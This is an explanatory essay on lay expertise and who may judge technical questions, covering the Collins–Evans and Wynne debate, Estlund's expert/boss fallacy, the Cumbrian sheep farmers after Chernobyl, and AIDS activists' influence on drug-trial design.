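# Lay expertise and the dispute over who may judge technical questions

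## What lay expertise is and why it is disputed

Lay expertise is specialist knowledge that people have without formal credentials in the subject. A beekeeper with no biology degree may understand a failing hive better than a visiting entomologist, and somebody who has lived with repetitive strain injury for ten years knows things about it that a doctor can only learn by asking. The term is used in science studies (also called science and technology studies, or STS), the social, historical and philosophical study of how people make and use science. Scholars in the field mostly agree that such knowledge exists, but they dispute how far it extends beyond a few small groups and what it entitles anyone to decide.

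The practical question behind the dispute is whose judgement should count, and for which part of the decision, when a public decision depends on unsettled science. *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the Cardiff University sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002), gives some ordinary examples: whether to eat British beef (this was shortly after the "mad cow" crisis), whether to prefer nuclear power to coal, and whether to want a quarry in the village. Collins and Evans write that a government risks paralysis if it refers such questions to the widest democratic process, and invites popular opposition if it follows the best expert advice. Governments can rarely wait for scientists to agree, because politics moves faster than research.

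Collins and Evans (2019), in a later chapter also called *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, add that it can take half a century or more to find out which decision was right. They therefore aim for the "best" decision, meaning one that takes the advice of the best experts available at the time. This assumes that somebody can identify those experts while the argument is still going on, which is much of what their critics doubt.

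### Knowing and having a right to decide

People who defend a public voice in technical matters often conflate two independent claims: that some people without credentials know relevant things, and that everyone affected by a decision has a right to a say in it.

Collins and Evans point out that people living near a proposed quarry will know very well what it would do to their surroundings, but may know nothing about what it would bring to the county or the country. Their interests also don't simply follow from what they know. A new quarry tends to lower house prices and to raise employment, wages and the takings of small shops, so a villager on a weekly wage can understand the damage perfectly and still want the quarry. Collins and Evans also imagine a group of London financiers buying hill farms as a weekend retreat and keeping the farmers on as managers. The rights of ownership would pass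 to the financiers, but the knowledge of sheep would stay with the farmers.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) argues that knowledge alone gives nobody a right to rule. He observes that a doctor knows more about medicine than the patient does, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis, and expertise is a tempting candidate. Estlund objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the step from "I know best" to "I should be in charge" the expert/boss fallacy.

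His argument does not depend on denying that some people know better. He grants that they do. The trouble is that other people can reasonably fail to recognise them. Suppose one religion is true and has political consequences. If knowledge conferred authority, its adherents could rightly rule over everyone who honestly doubted it, and few people would accept that about a religion other than their own. Estlund had used the same reasoning in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) against the idea that economists, since they know best about economics, should have more votes. It is enough, he replied, that some reasonable citizens could doubt it. (Not every doubt counts. He sets aside objections that rest on, say, a belief in one race's right to rule the others.)

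Estlund is equally firm that knowledge still matters in politics. If fairness were all that mattered, a coin toss would do as well as an election and cost less. He compares democracy with trial by jury. A verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, but it would not bind anyone if trials did not tend to separate the guilty from the innocent. So a decision procedure needs to draw on knowledge without giving authority to whoever has it.

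People can just as easily make the opposite mistake of treating a right to take part in a decision as technical expertise. Villagers may have the right to vote on a quarry without knowing whether the blasting will crack the aquifer.

### From deference to the question of limits

Collins and Evans describe the history of science studies as a series of waves. They admit that they "simplify outrageously", but their account is useful because it explains why a dispute about farmers and patients became a dispute about the whole field.

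In the first wave, in the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists mostly took the authority of science for granted and tried to explain why it succeeded. Good scientific training seemed to qualify people to speak decisively in their own field and often in other people's. Technical advice came from the top down, and hardly anyone in the field thought it could work any other way. This outlook lost its academic standing during the 1970s, after the historian Thomas Kuhn's work on scientific revolutions and the studies that followed it.

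The second wave began in the early 1970s and continues today. Its researchers studied how scientists end their disputes, and found that experiments and theories alone do not settle them. Collins contributed the idea of the "experimenter's regress". Physicists trying to detect gravitational waves for the first time could not test a detector by checking that it gave the right reading, because the right reading was itself in dispute. The argument had to be settled by reputation, trust and a shared sense of which laboratory was competent. In some cases, ordinary politics settled the dispute. The historian Steven Shapin found that students of the brain in nineteenth-century Edinburgh saw anatomical features that matched their own position in the city's politics.

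These researchers also noticed that people further from a scientific dispute tend to be more certain about it. Specialists involved in the dispute hear every counter-argument and stay unsure for a long time, while scientists one step away, who follow it through colleagues and journals, make up their minds sooner. The public usually sees only the finished result. When a dispute becomes public early, people who are used to finished science see specialists contradict one another and change their minds, and are tempted to conclude that one opinion is as good as another.

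Collins did not want that conclusion. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* he said that his group had been trying to show that science was "a craft embedded in society, not a logical machine", and that a much larger postmodern movement with an anti-science flavour then swamped the early work. He changed his emphasis in the 2002 paper, where he and Evans credit the second wave with solving the Problem of Legitimacy. Technical decisions lose public acceptance when credentialed experts make them alone, and there are also good intellectual reasons to include other people. Including them raises the Problem of Extension, which is the need for a basis for limiting who takes part. Collins and Evans propose a third wave that would find this basis in a theory of who is an expert. They concede that the pressing problem in practice was still the older one, that qualified experts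 were making judgments behind closed doors.

The first part of this story needs correcting as it applies to the public. Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, has spent much of his career studying how people respond to official scientists. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, Wynne (2006) rejects as a "creation myth" the common view that the British trusted scientists until the mad cow crisis of 1996. He writes that many people were openly mistrustful well before then, and that what looked like trust was often the reluctant acquiescence of people who knew they had to depend on experts. His evidence counts against the idea that the public deferred to scientists, not the idea that sociologists did.

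### Ignorance, risk and the choice of question

Much of the second wave's work on the public criticised the deficit model, the assumption that people disagree with experts because they lack knowledge. A council relies on this model when it answers every objection to a new incinerator with another leaflet about emissions. Wynne traces the first explicit statements of the model to the dispute over nuclear power in the 1970s, when scientists began to contrast "real" with "perceived" risk. They complained that the public did not understand that routine emissions from a power station were less dangerous than driving a car or riding a bicycle. The same reasoning returned in the 1990s, after more than 30 per cent of respondents in European surveys appeared to believe that only genetically modified tomatoes contain genes.

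Wynne accepts that the public is ignorant of much science but denies that this explains its opposition. An American survey that Collins and Evans cite gives him some support. In it, 30 per cent of college graduates, and 24 per cent of people who considered themselves very informed about science, opposed research on embryonic stem cells. Those figures show that education does not abolish opposition, but they cannot by themselves show that it has no effect. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, tested the deficit model and its rival together on quantitative data and found that knowledge clearly does matter to people's attitudes, though less simply than the deficit model implies.

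Wynne attributes such disagreements to framing rather than ignorance. Framing is the choice of what a public issue is about, and it determines which questions and knowledge count. At a hearing on the quarry, the planners may ask how much dust the village can tolerate while the villagers ask whether the valley should have a quarry at all. In the nuclear debate, officials took "risk" to mean deaths from the radiation that power stations routinely release. That definition left out long-lived waste, uranium mining, nuclear weapons, civil liberties and how many more stations would follow the first. Somebody who worried about plutonium was raising a different issue, not misreading the emissions figures. Regulators likewise asked only whether genetically modified food was safe, when many people also wanted to know who was driving the technology and for what purpose.

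In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, Wynne (2008) argues that when officials call something a "risk issue", they are claiming that the public's concerns are only about risk. On that assumption, anyone who hears the risk assessment and still objects must have misunderstood or rejected the science. He thinks this framing is why institutions keep announcing the end of the deficit model and then reinventing it.

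The political danger is technocracy, or rule by technical experts over matters that others have a right to decide. The deficit model encourages technocracy because, as Bauer (2007) notes, if the public is ignorant, decision makers have a reason to disqualify it from science policy altogether. But not every decision by experts is technocratic. In Britain a committee of economists sets interest rates, but it works towards a target that others have set, and Collins and Evans point out that there is little demand to replace such bodies with something more participatory. The arrangement would be much more technocratic if the economists also chose the target, because they would then be deciding how much unemployment the country should accept to keep prices steady. Fiorino writes in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* that experts have not made politics unnecessary where they do have influence,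 although many observers once expected that they would.

### Words for kinds of expert

Collins and Evans reject the phrase "lay expertise". A dictionary they quote defines a layman as someone who is not an expert, which makes "lay expert" a contradiction in terms. They also worry that if people who are not experts can have expertise, anyone might seem to be an expert, and the word would no longer distinguish anybody. They speak instead of the experience-based expert, who has specialist skill gained through practice but no certificate for it. One example is the long-term sufferer from repetitive strain injury. They think such patients have some of the knowledge needed to understand the illness, though perhaps not all of it. But they don't think experience alone is enough. A person may have vast experience of lying in bed in the morning without being an expert at it, since anybody could do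 it as well at the first attempt.

They place the core-set at the centre of any scientific dispute. This is the small group of specialists whose own experiments or theories bear directly on the question, perhaps a dozen people or half a dozen research groups. If the question is whether a new headache pill works, the core-set is the few teams that have tested it and does not include the family doctor who prescribes it.

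The other two terms describe how far someone has got into a field, and Collins and Evans drew them from their own work. A sociologist who sets out to study physicists begins with no expertise in physics. After enough time among them, he may gain interactional expertise, which is enough command of a field's language to discuss it with its practitioners and hold their interest, without being able to do the work. He only occasionally reaches contributory expertise, which is enough skill to add to the field by doing the work. In the art world, the painter has contributory expertise and the critic has interactional expertise. Some people have contributory expertise without interactional expertise. They are very good at a job but have no idea how to discuss it with scientists, so scientists may not listen to them.

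Collins and Evans want to say in advance who counts as an expert on the technical part of a decision, with or without certificates, and to leave the rest to everyone with a stake. Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard both replied to them, Jasanoff in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). These critics hold that drawing the line between the technical part and the rest is a political act, and that such a theory returns public questions to technicians. The argument continues. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025), in *Virtual diversity revisited*, compare science and politics to the oil and water in an emulsion, which are hard to separate but are still two substances. They quote Jasanoff as saying, in a recent lecture, that expert institutions exercise authority that is political "in the very same way that our elected bodies are political".

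## Cumbrian sheep farmers after the Chernobyl fallout

Much of the argument about lay expertise goes back to the hill sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, whom Wynne studied in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. A week later, rain brought radioactive caesium down on the Cumbrian fells. In June the British government stopped the farmers from selling their sheep, and ministers expected the ban to last three weeks. The last restrictions in Britain ended 26 years later. The farmers knew mostly about sheep and grass, and scientists worked out why the caesium stayed, so the story often told of farmers who knew better than physicists is only partly right.

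### From a three-week ban to 2012

The heaviest rain fell between 2 and 4 May. By 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food had found 1,500 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram (Bq/kg) in lamb from the fells. The official action level was 1,000 Bq/kg. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) Anne Nisbet, a radiation protection scientist who worked on the problem in the 1990s, gives these details in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (2026).

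The ministry held off at first because the contaminated lambs were not ready for slaughter. In early June a minister said in a written answer that "no specific action is required at present" (Hansard, *Written Answers To Questions*, 1986). The agriculture minister, Michael Jopling, later explained that new tests had then found some contaminated lambs already coming onto the market (Hansard). On 20 June he banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in south-west Cumbria and parts of north Wales for 21 days. Scotland followed four days later. Jopling told the Commons that caesium levels "will diminish before the animals are marketed" (Hansard, 1986). In the Lords the same day, his colleague Lord Belstead said he very much hoped that 21 days would be the maximum (Hansard).

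Nisbet's figures for the farms and sheep under restriction at the start are as follows.

| | Farms | Sheep |
|---|---|---|
| England | 1,670 | 867,000 |
| Wales | 5,100 | 2,000,000 |
| Scotland | 2,900 | 1,358,000 |
| Northern Ireland | 122 | 53,000 |
| Total | 9,792 | 4,278,000 |

That was about a fifth of all the sheep in the country. Wynne counts only about 500 farms in the first Cumbrian area. The official totals are higher, probably in part because they include holdings without sheep. Of the more than 1,200 Cumbrian holdings that Jopling released on 3 July, only 549 had sheep, he told the Commons (Hansard). He kept the holdings not yet released under restriction for three more weeks. On 24 July the government released about 280 more and kept the remainder under restriction, this time with no end date, until tests showed that the caesium had fallen, Belstead announced (Hansard).

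Hill farmers could have coped with the first ban, since hardly any hill lambs are ready to sell before late August. An open-ended ban threatened to ruin them because a hill farm has little valley grass, and if the unsold lambs stayed to graze it, both they and the breeding ewes would starve. In August the government therefore let farmers sell contaminated sheep marked with indelible paint. The buyer could not slaughter a marked sheep until its caesium level had fallen. The price of marked sheep collapsed, and many lowland farmers bought them, waited, and resold them at a large profit.

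By October 1986 fewer than 300,000 sheep remained under restriction. By August 1990 the number of restricted farms in England and Wales had fallen by about 90 per cent, but over the next ten years it fell by only another 4 per cent. Northern Ireland lifted its last controls in 2000 and Scotland in 2010. *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (Wearne, 2012), a paper for the board of the Food Standards Agency, reports that this left 327 restricted farms in north Wales and 8 in Cumbria. The agency, which had taken over from the ministry, ended the controls on those farms on 1 June 2012.

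### Why three weeks looked like enough

Lambs excrete caesium quickly. On clean pasture they lose about half of it every 12 days, so a lamb that starts at $C_0$ has, after $t$ days,

$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/12}$

On the ministry's assumptions, a lamb at 1,500 Bq/kg would take $12 \times \log_2 1.5$ days, or about 7, to fall to 1,000. Three weeks is one and three-quarter half-lives, which divides any reading by about 3.36. A three-week ban would therefore clear any lamb that started below about 3,360 Bq/kg, more than twice the reading from the middle of May.

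The government's scientists assumed that new grass would come up nearly free of caesium. They had taken their model from soils like lowland clay, where this is roughly true because rain washes the caesium off the grass and the clay binds it. The assumption failed in the uplands, where the soil is acidic and peaty, with little clay. Caesium stays chemically mobile in this soil, so roots take it up and the sheep eat it again. According to Wynne, researchers had studied peaty soils before 1986 for erosion and for how deep substances sink into them, but not for the chemical mobility of caesium.

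The arithmetic changes once the grass keeps supplying caesium. Suppose that it does so at a steady rate. The lamb then moves towards a level $L$, at which it takes in as much each day as it loses:

$C(t) = L + (C_0 - L) \times 2^{-t/12}$

If $L$ is 800 Bq/kg (the pasture figures here are illustrative), a lamb that starts at 1,500 now needs almost 22 days to fall to 1,000, so it is still slightly above that level when the three-week ban ends. If $L$ is 1,200, the lamb is still at about 1,290 after three weeks and will never get below 1,000 while $L$ stays that high. The wait then depends on how slowly the caesium leaves the soil and the plants. Radioactive decay helps little, because caesium-137 takes about thirty years to lose half its activity.

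The scientists were therefore right about how quickly lambs lose caesium but had misjudged the soil. John Gummer, a junior agriculture minister, told the Commons on 24 October 1986 that upland sheep lost their caesium very rapidly once they moved to clean pasture. He attributed the persistently high readings in the hills to the peaty soil and the grazing habits of hill sheep. His speech, recorded in Hansard, shows that the ministry had identified the main cause within about four months of the ban. This qualifies Wynne's account, in which the mistake only became apparent over the next two years.

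But Gummer had not accepted its implications. He expected frost and new spring growth to help, and he saw no reason why Chernobyl's caesium should not become immobilised as caesium had elsewhere. By February 1988 another minister was refusing to make any prediction until more research was complete (Hansard, 1988). In 1989 a minister reported that the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, a research body with a laboratory in Cumbria, had suggested that caesium held in the layer of dead plant matter under grass and heather could explain why the contamination lasted (Hansard, 1989).

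### What the farmers knew

Wynne and two interviewers, Peter and Jean Williams, carried out more than 50 interviews, each lasting one to two hours. They talked to farmers and farmers' wives in the restricted areas, and also to ministry officials, scientists and farmers' representatives. They made several repeat visits, which let them see some beliefs change, and they attended public meetings and livestock markets. This is a good way to learn what farmers thought of the scientists. It is weaker evidence of what anybody had expected in June 1986, because the interviews came afterwards. (The reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, writing about a book that seemed to take Wynne's study as its model, also remarked that researchers had interviewed people only once a problem had arisen.)

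In the interviews, farmers described a lot of bad advice from officials about sheep. Officials told them to keep the lambs a little longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. By the arithmetic above, this would have worked if there had been enough grass. One farmer said that the valley would "be reduced to a desert in days". Another remembered an official who expected caesium levels to fall once the sheep were on bought-in feed, and who mentioned straw, though the farmer had never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw as fodder.

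The timing of sales mattered more. A farmer who sells twenty fat lambs leaves more grass for the next twenty, which then fatten faster. If he keeps them all, every lamb does worse, and so do the ewes that have to produce next year's lambs. Nisbet, drawing on a 1989 article by Wynne, describes the decision about when to sell as a craft judgement that takes in prices, pasture, disease, the condition of the ewes and the farmer's need for cash. Spring lambs are a hill farm's only significant income of the year, so officials who told farmers to wait a few weeks were asking for much more than they realised. Some farmers did wait, found that the caesium levels had not fallen, and then lost their compensation because they had not sold within the set period.

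In a field trial, scientists spread bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium, on plots of fell at different concentrations, and fenced sheep in so they could compare those on each plot with those on untreated land. The farmers warned them that hill sheep are used to roaming over open land and would lose condition in a pen, which would ruin the experiment. Wynne writes that the scientists ignored this and later quietly abandoned the trials for the reasons the farmers had given. In a footnote, however, he adds that the scientists did report the weight loss in their published paper, but suggested that the bentonite itself might be to blame. He objects that they did not consider the fences. Both explanations could be true, but the farmers had pointed out a flaw before the trial that its designers should have dealt with.

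Officials knew more about hill farming than some of these stories suggest. When an MP asked why farmers had not been told to bring their animals indoors while the radioactive rain was falling, Jopling answered that the fells had no buildings to put them in. On the first day of the ban, a peer warned that lambs held back too long would get too fat and lose value, and within five weeks the government had promised to compensate farmers for that loss. Gummer said the later schemes came out of long talks with the farming unions. Wynne's criticism is strongest on the practical advice and the trial, where people who had never managed a hill flock gave instructions to hill farmers.

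He also thinks the scientists' tone did as much harm as their errors. Farmers were used to weather, disease and markets they could not control, and they distrusted anyone who sounded certain. The scientists had first said the fallout would have no effect, then that the effect would last three weeks, and they had not admitted either mistake. "They'd have been far better to keep their traps shut and wait," one farmer said. The farmer said his own theory was that "we don't know".

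### Sellafield

Many farmers did not believe that the caesium came from Chernobyl. They suspected Sellafield, a nuclear complex on the coast below the fells that reprocesses spent fuel. In 1957, when the site was called Windscale, a reactor there caught fire and spread iodine and caesium over much the same area as the later fallout. Nearby farmers had to pour away their milk for weeks, and the authorities kept much about the fire secret for decades. In 1986 the Cumbrian land that stayed under restriction formed a crescent almost centred on the plant, which one farmer described, with some irony, as "like a magnet".

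The scientists had a strong argument against this. Nuclear fuel produces both caesium-137 and caesium-134, but caesium-134 decays much faster, losing half its activity in about two years, so old caesium contains relatively little of it. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in a typical sample from Sellafield. On the first day of the ban, Jopling had told the Commons that the ratio in the lambs was characteristic of Chernobyl and not of anything to do with Sellafield.

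The farmers asked for measurements from before 1986, which would have shown whether the fells were already contaminated. The ministry first referred them to figures from after Chernobyl, and then to earlier ones that covered only the coastal strip. Nisbet confirms that nobody had measured the nearby uplands, so the farmers' question was a good one that could not be answered directly.

Wynne, citing evidence given to a Commons committee in 1988, reports that officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from "other sources", including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. This partly supports the farmers. One of them had told interviewers that there had probably been low-level fallout ever since Sellafield opened and that "Chernobyl has gone on top of it", which was closer to the truth than the official line that Sellafield had nothing to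 do with it. But anyone who believed that none of the caesium came from Chernobyl was wrong, and Wynne does not say how much of the older caesium came from the fire and how much from the weapons tests.

Wynne was interested in how the farmers reached their view. When the interviewers asked why they doubted the scientists about the source of the caesium, many began talking about the 1957 fire. Wynne did not at first see this as an answer, but then realised that they were explaining why they would not take these institutions' word for anything. He concludes that people judge scientific claims partly by whether earlier predictions came true, whether the scientists admit mistakes, and whom they work for. This is a sensible way to decide how far to trust somebody, but it could not establish what proportion of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and some farmers who relied on it got that question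 wrong.

They mostly kept these suspicions to themselves. Sellafield employed about 5,000 people, including the farmers' relatives and neighbours. Farmers who doubted the official account in an interview at home would not say so to the press. An opinion survey might well have recorded them as "don't know".

### Who foresaw the long contamination?

The legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman gives the popular version of the case in the abstract of *The Physicist and the Shepherd*, a paper on what the case might teach about governing artificial intelligence. In this version, the physicists predicted that the problem would last no more than three weeks, the farmers predicted "years, if not a decade", and the farmers were right.

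No farmer whom Wynne quotes makes that prediction. He reports that farmers lost money by holding on to their lambs as the scientists advised, and those farmers can hardly have expected ten years of contamination. Nisbet quotes a Welsh farmer who told the BBC in 2011 that "we were told, and presumed" that it would all be over in weeks or months. Some Cumbrian farmers did accuse the scientists of having known all along how long it would last, but they said this in hindsight and were not making a forecast.

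The ecologists who told Wynne they had known also said they had warned the government at the time, and that it ignored them because physicists' ways of thinking dominated its official advice. This too is a claim made after the event. Wynne calls the whole matter "extremely complex" and left it for further research. The one warning with a firm date came on 20 June 1986, the first day of the ban, when Labour's Brynmor John told the Commons, without naming a source, that "we understand" the contamination might continue for many years.

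In early 1988 the north Wales group of the Country Landowners' Association said that restrictions might have to last 30 years, the closest that anyone on the farming side came to a correct long forecast. A minister replied that there was "no evidence" for this (Hansard, 1988). The restrictions in north Wales went on for another 24 years, so the landowners were much closer than the ministry had been in its earlier predictions. But their reasoning was poor. They had argued that only erosion would remove the caesium, and the minister pointed out that this rested on a study of silt loam in the United States, which was hardly relevant to Welsh peat. They had made the same kind of mistake as the government's scientists in 1986, applying a result from one soil to another.

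The farmers did not discover the soil error either. Wynne credits none of them with it, and describes a search for the reasons after the readings had stayed high. The useful disagreement about how long the caesium would last seems to have been between scientists who relied on the clay model and scientists who knew upland ecology. The farmers were right about how to run a hill farm under restriction and about the flaw in the trial, and they were right to distrust the certainty of people who had already been wrong twice. Collins and Evans later presented them as experience-based experts whom the authorities should have consulted, a reading that Wynne thought too narrow.

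### Joint measurement and the end of the controls

Relations improved slowly, and mostly through measurement. Inspectors came to the farms with hand-held detectors, and the farmers gathered the sheep and helped to hold them. At first this did the scientists' reputation no good. One farmer told Wynne's interviewers about a day when 13 or 14 sheep failed the test, the inspector tried them again, and the number came down to three. "It makes you wonder a bit," he said. (Sheep jump about, and the inspector has to hold the detector against the animal's backside.)

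Nisbet describes a longer period. Farmers discussed the readings with the monitoring teams and learned what the numbers meant, which she thinks gave them back some dignity. They came to trust the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, whose scientists lived in the area and were open about what they did not know, but they never came to trust the central ministry. In the summer, when contamination peaked, inspectors tested every sheep on selected farms as it came off the fell, to see whether the farm could be released for good. Farmers widely accepted these surveys. Monitors also checked more than 11,000 carcasses at slaughterhouses in 1989 and found none above the limit.

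She calls all this "co-expertise". Her account is well informed but not neutral, since she took part in some of the work and commented on the later dose assessment. She also reports that twenty years of cooperation did not shorten the restrictions, which counts against any simple success story. In 1997 scientists from the National Radiological Protection Board discussed the alternatives with farmers, unions, conservation bodies and officials. They considered improving the upland pasture, supplying clean feed, and dosing sheep with Prussian blue, a compound that reduces how much caesium the gut absorbs. Farmers or other groups rejected many of these, in some cases because they would harm protected land or the natural image of upland lamb, and the monitoring continued as before.

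The restrictions ended because the experts changed what they measured. The 1,000 Bq/kg limit applied to each sheep, but few people get a year's meat from one animal, so the risk to a person depends on how much lamb they eat and how contaminated it is on average. Field (2011) points out in *An Assessment of Radiocaesium Activity Concentrations in Sheep in Restricted Areas* that a farm with a few sheep over the limit may expose its customers to less caesium than a farm with no sheep over the limit but a higher average.

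Field's team at the Food Standards Agency tested sheep in the summers of 2010 and 2011, straight after they came off the upland pasture. They found sheep above the old limit of 1,000 Bq/kg on 4 of the 78 farms, and the highest reading was 1,433. They then estimated the dose to somebody who eats a lot of lamb, 20 kg a year, and buys all of it from one restricted farm. Depending on the farm, the dose ranged from less than 0.05 to 0.21 millisieverts a year (a millisievert measures radiation dose by the harm it may do). The usual reference level for long-term exposure is 1 millisievert. Lamb exactly at the old limit would have given the same person a dose of only 0.26 millisieverts, and reaching 1 millisievert would have required lamb averaging about 3,850 Bq/kg.

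By then monitoring cost the agency around £320,000 a year and made almost no difference to anybody's dose. No Cumbrian sheep had failed the test for several years. When the agency consulted the public on ending the controls, a number of farmers, mostly Welsh, objected. They accepted that the meat was safe but, Wearne reports, worried that a few sheep above 1,000 Bq/kg would now reach the shops, and that shoppers who had heard for 25 years that this was the limit would stop buying Welsh lamb. The agency planned a publicity campaign with the unions and the meat trade to address this, and ended the controls anyway. Nisbet writes that the agency received no complaints from consumers.

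## AIDS activists and the design of drug trials

When the Cumbrian farmers warned that fences would ruin the bentonite trial, the scientists went ahead anyway. In the same years, people with AIDS in the United States were complaining about the design of drug trials, and researchers eventually gave way on many points. By the mid-1990s, activists who had started with no scientific training were voting members of the government committees that oversaw AIDS drug research.

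The sociologist Steven Epstein interviewed many of the activists, researchers and officials involved. His article *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) analyses how the activists won credibility, and his book *Impure Science* (1996) tells the history at length. The article had 1,654 citations on Google Scholar by June 2024, according to Joubert's encyclopedia entry on it. Epstein admits to strong sympathies for the activists but adds that no party had all the answers. Eric Feldman admired the book in his review, *AIDS and Objectivity* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), but objected that Epstein writes of an "AIDS movement" and "mainstream science" when his evidence comes mostly from gay activists in a few organisations and a small set of influential scientists.

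Doctors first recognised AIDS in 1981. HIV, the virus that causes it, gradually destroys the helper T cells that direct the body's defences, until the patient catches infections that a healthy person would fight off. The deadliest of these was pneumocystis pneumonia. After a blood test for HIV became available in 1985, many young and outwardly healthy people learned that they carried the virus and probably had some years to do something about it. Many were gay men in cities that already had gay newspapers and political organisations. Some of their campaigners had already argued with doctors and persuaded psychiatrists to stop listing homosexuality as an illness.

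### How a placebo trial works

Patients often improve for reasons unrelated to the drug they are taking, so a doctor who gives a new drug to ten people and sees six get better can't tell how much the drug did. In a randomised trial, researchers assign each participant by chance to one of two groups, called arms. One arm gets the drug and the other gets a placebo, a dummy pill that looks the same. With enough participants, random assignment makes the two arms roughly alike in age, sickness and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so a large difference between them at the end is very probably due to the drug. In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting which pill, so their hopes cannot affect the results.

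The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States, usually asked for three rounds of trials. A small Phase I trial looked for side effects and a workable dose, a Phase II trial tested whether the drug worked, and a larger Phase III trial confirmed the result. The process typically took six or eight years.

The first AIDS drug to be approved was AZT, a failed cancer drug from the 1960s that makes it harder for HIV to copy itself. In the Phase II trial, 145 patients took AZT and 137 took a placebo. By September 1986, 19 people on the placebo had died and only one on AZT. If AZT had made no difference, a split that heavily in its favour among twenty deaths would have happened by chance less than once in 100,000 trials. The board that monitored the trial stopped it early so that everyone could have the drug, and the FDA approved AZT in March 1987 without waiting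 for Phase III. AZT did not cure AIDS, and about a quarter of those who took it in the trial became anaemic and a fifth needed blood transfusions.

The AZT trial showed that the drug kept people alive, but it could do so only because enough patients died without it. Scientists as well as lay people objected to this. Mathilde Krim, a cancer researcher who helped lead a foundation for AIDS research, called the trial an insult to morality. She suggested comparing treated patients with the medical records of similar patients from earlier years. An FDA official later explained that this comparison could mislead because doctors were getting better at diagnosing and managing AIDS, so patients on a new drug might outlive earlier patients even if the drug did nothing.

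Douglas Richman, one of the AZT researchers, also replied that doctors had sincerely believed in several earlier antiviral treatments, such as corticosteroids for chronic hepatitis B, until placebo trials showed that they did more harm than a placebo. He also thought that without a placebo arm, doctors would probably have abandoned AZT, because its side effects appeared quickly and its benefits took more than six weeks to show. These are good arguments for placebo trials in general, but the people in the placebo arm bore the burden, and future patients would get most of the benefit.

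### Rules that participants would not keep

Once AZT was on the market, researchers could no longer ethically give only a placebo to patients with advanced AIDS. They still used placebos in trials of AZT for people with HIV who were not yet seriously ill. One of these trials, 019, had 428 people on placebo, and researchers expected it to run for several years. Its rules also forbade participants to take medicine that might prevent pneumocystis, a deadly pneumonia. Researchers set such rules because it is harder to tell what a drug has done if everyone is taking several others, but to the participants this rule meant risking pneumocystis to make the trial's result clearer.

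Trials also turned away many people who wanted to join. Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist, was going blind from a viral infection of the retina. He could not enter a trial of a drug for it because he had already tried another drug. His roommate was putting off all treatment to stay eligible. "You only get to be a pure subject once," Sutton said. At one New York site, researchers screened 150 people with AIDS for a trial of the drug ddI and found three who qualified. Until 1986, trials routinely excluded women of childbearing age in case a drug harmed a fetus, and many continued to do so afterwards.

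Participants responded by breaking the rules. Epstein collected reports of patients in the first AZT trial who opened their capsules and tasted them to find out whether they had AZT, which was bitter, or the placebo, which was sweet. After the manufacturer made the placebo bitter too, patients took their pills to chemists for analysis. Others pooled their pills so that everyone would get at least some AZT.

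This kind of sharing makes a trial slower. If one in five people on the placebo secretly takes the drug and gets its full benefit, the difference between the two arms shrinks by a fifth. The number of participants a trial needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of that difference, so the researchers need about 1.56 times as many people ($1/0.8^2$) to get an equally clear answer.

It is hard to say how common the cheating was. Blood tests found AZT in few of the people on placebo, and Paul Volberding, who led the 019 trial, thought the problem was incredibly small. He and his colleagues also pointed out that pill-sharing makes a drug look less effective than it is, so it could not explain the benefit that 019 found. But in a trial of a weaker drug, the same amount of sharing might have hidden the benefit completely.

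### How the activists became credible

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, or ACT UP, began in New York in early 1987 and was best known for its street protests, but some of its members also read trial protocols. Mark Harrington, who became a leader of the New York chapter's Treatment and Data Committee, had studied German critical theory and was writing scripts for a film company. He stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. In San Francisco, Brenda Lein came home from her first meeting with a foot-high stack of papers about a single substance. She read it about ten times before it made sense, and concluded that medicine, like surfing, was a subculture with its own lingo.

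The activists usually learned backwards, starting with a trial that patients had been asked to join, then working out how the drug was supposed to act, and then studying the biology of the virus and the workings of the agencies. Epstein thinks their technical knowledge mattered so much because researchers felt bound by their own habits of argument to answer anyone who could make a technical point. The activists made mistakes at first. Richman said he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk to the researchers, but he later regarded Harrington as an important contributor. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's AIDS trials as head of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, thought that some activists had no idea what they were talking about and that others were more brilliant than some of the scientists.

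Learning the science would probably not have been enough. The activists also claimed to speak for people with AIDS, which was open to question. In a survey of 413 members of ACT UP in New York, 80 per cent were men, 78 per cent were white and 35 per cent had done some postgraduate study. Most did not have HIV. Michelle Roland, a prominent activist in San Francisco, said in hindsight that she had represented activists, who were only a subset of people with AIDS. Donald Abrams, a gay doctor who ran AIDS trials in the same city, asked what right they had to speak for the gay community when he belonged to it too. Researchers dealt with them anyway, because ACT UP could bring out a thousand angry demonstrators and nobody else was offering to say what patients wanted.

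Epstein also describes how activists combined moral and methodological arguments. A newspaper investigation in 1989 found that Black and Latino people made up 42 per cent of adult AIDS patients in the United States but only 20 per cent of participants in the government's trials. For people who injected drugs, the figures were 28 and 11 per cent. Activists said this was unfair because a trial was often the only way to get a new drug. They also said it was bad science because a drug might act differently in people it had not been tested on. Researchers who wanted uniform groups found it hard to answer both complaints at once.

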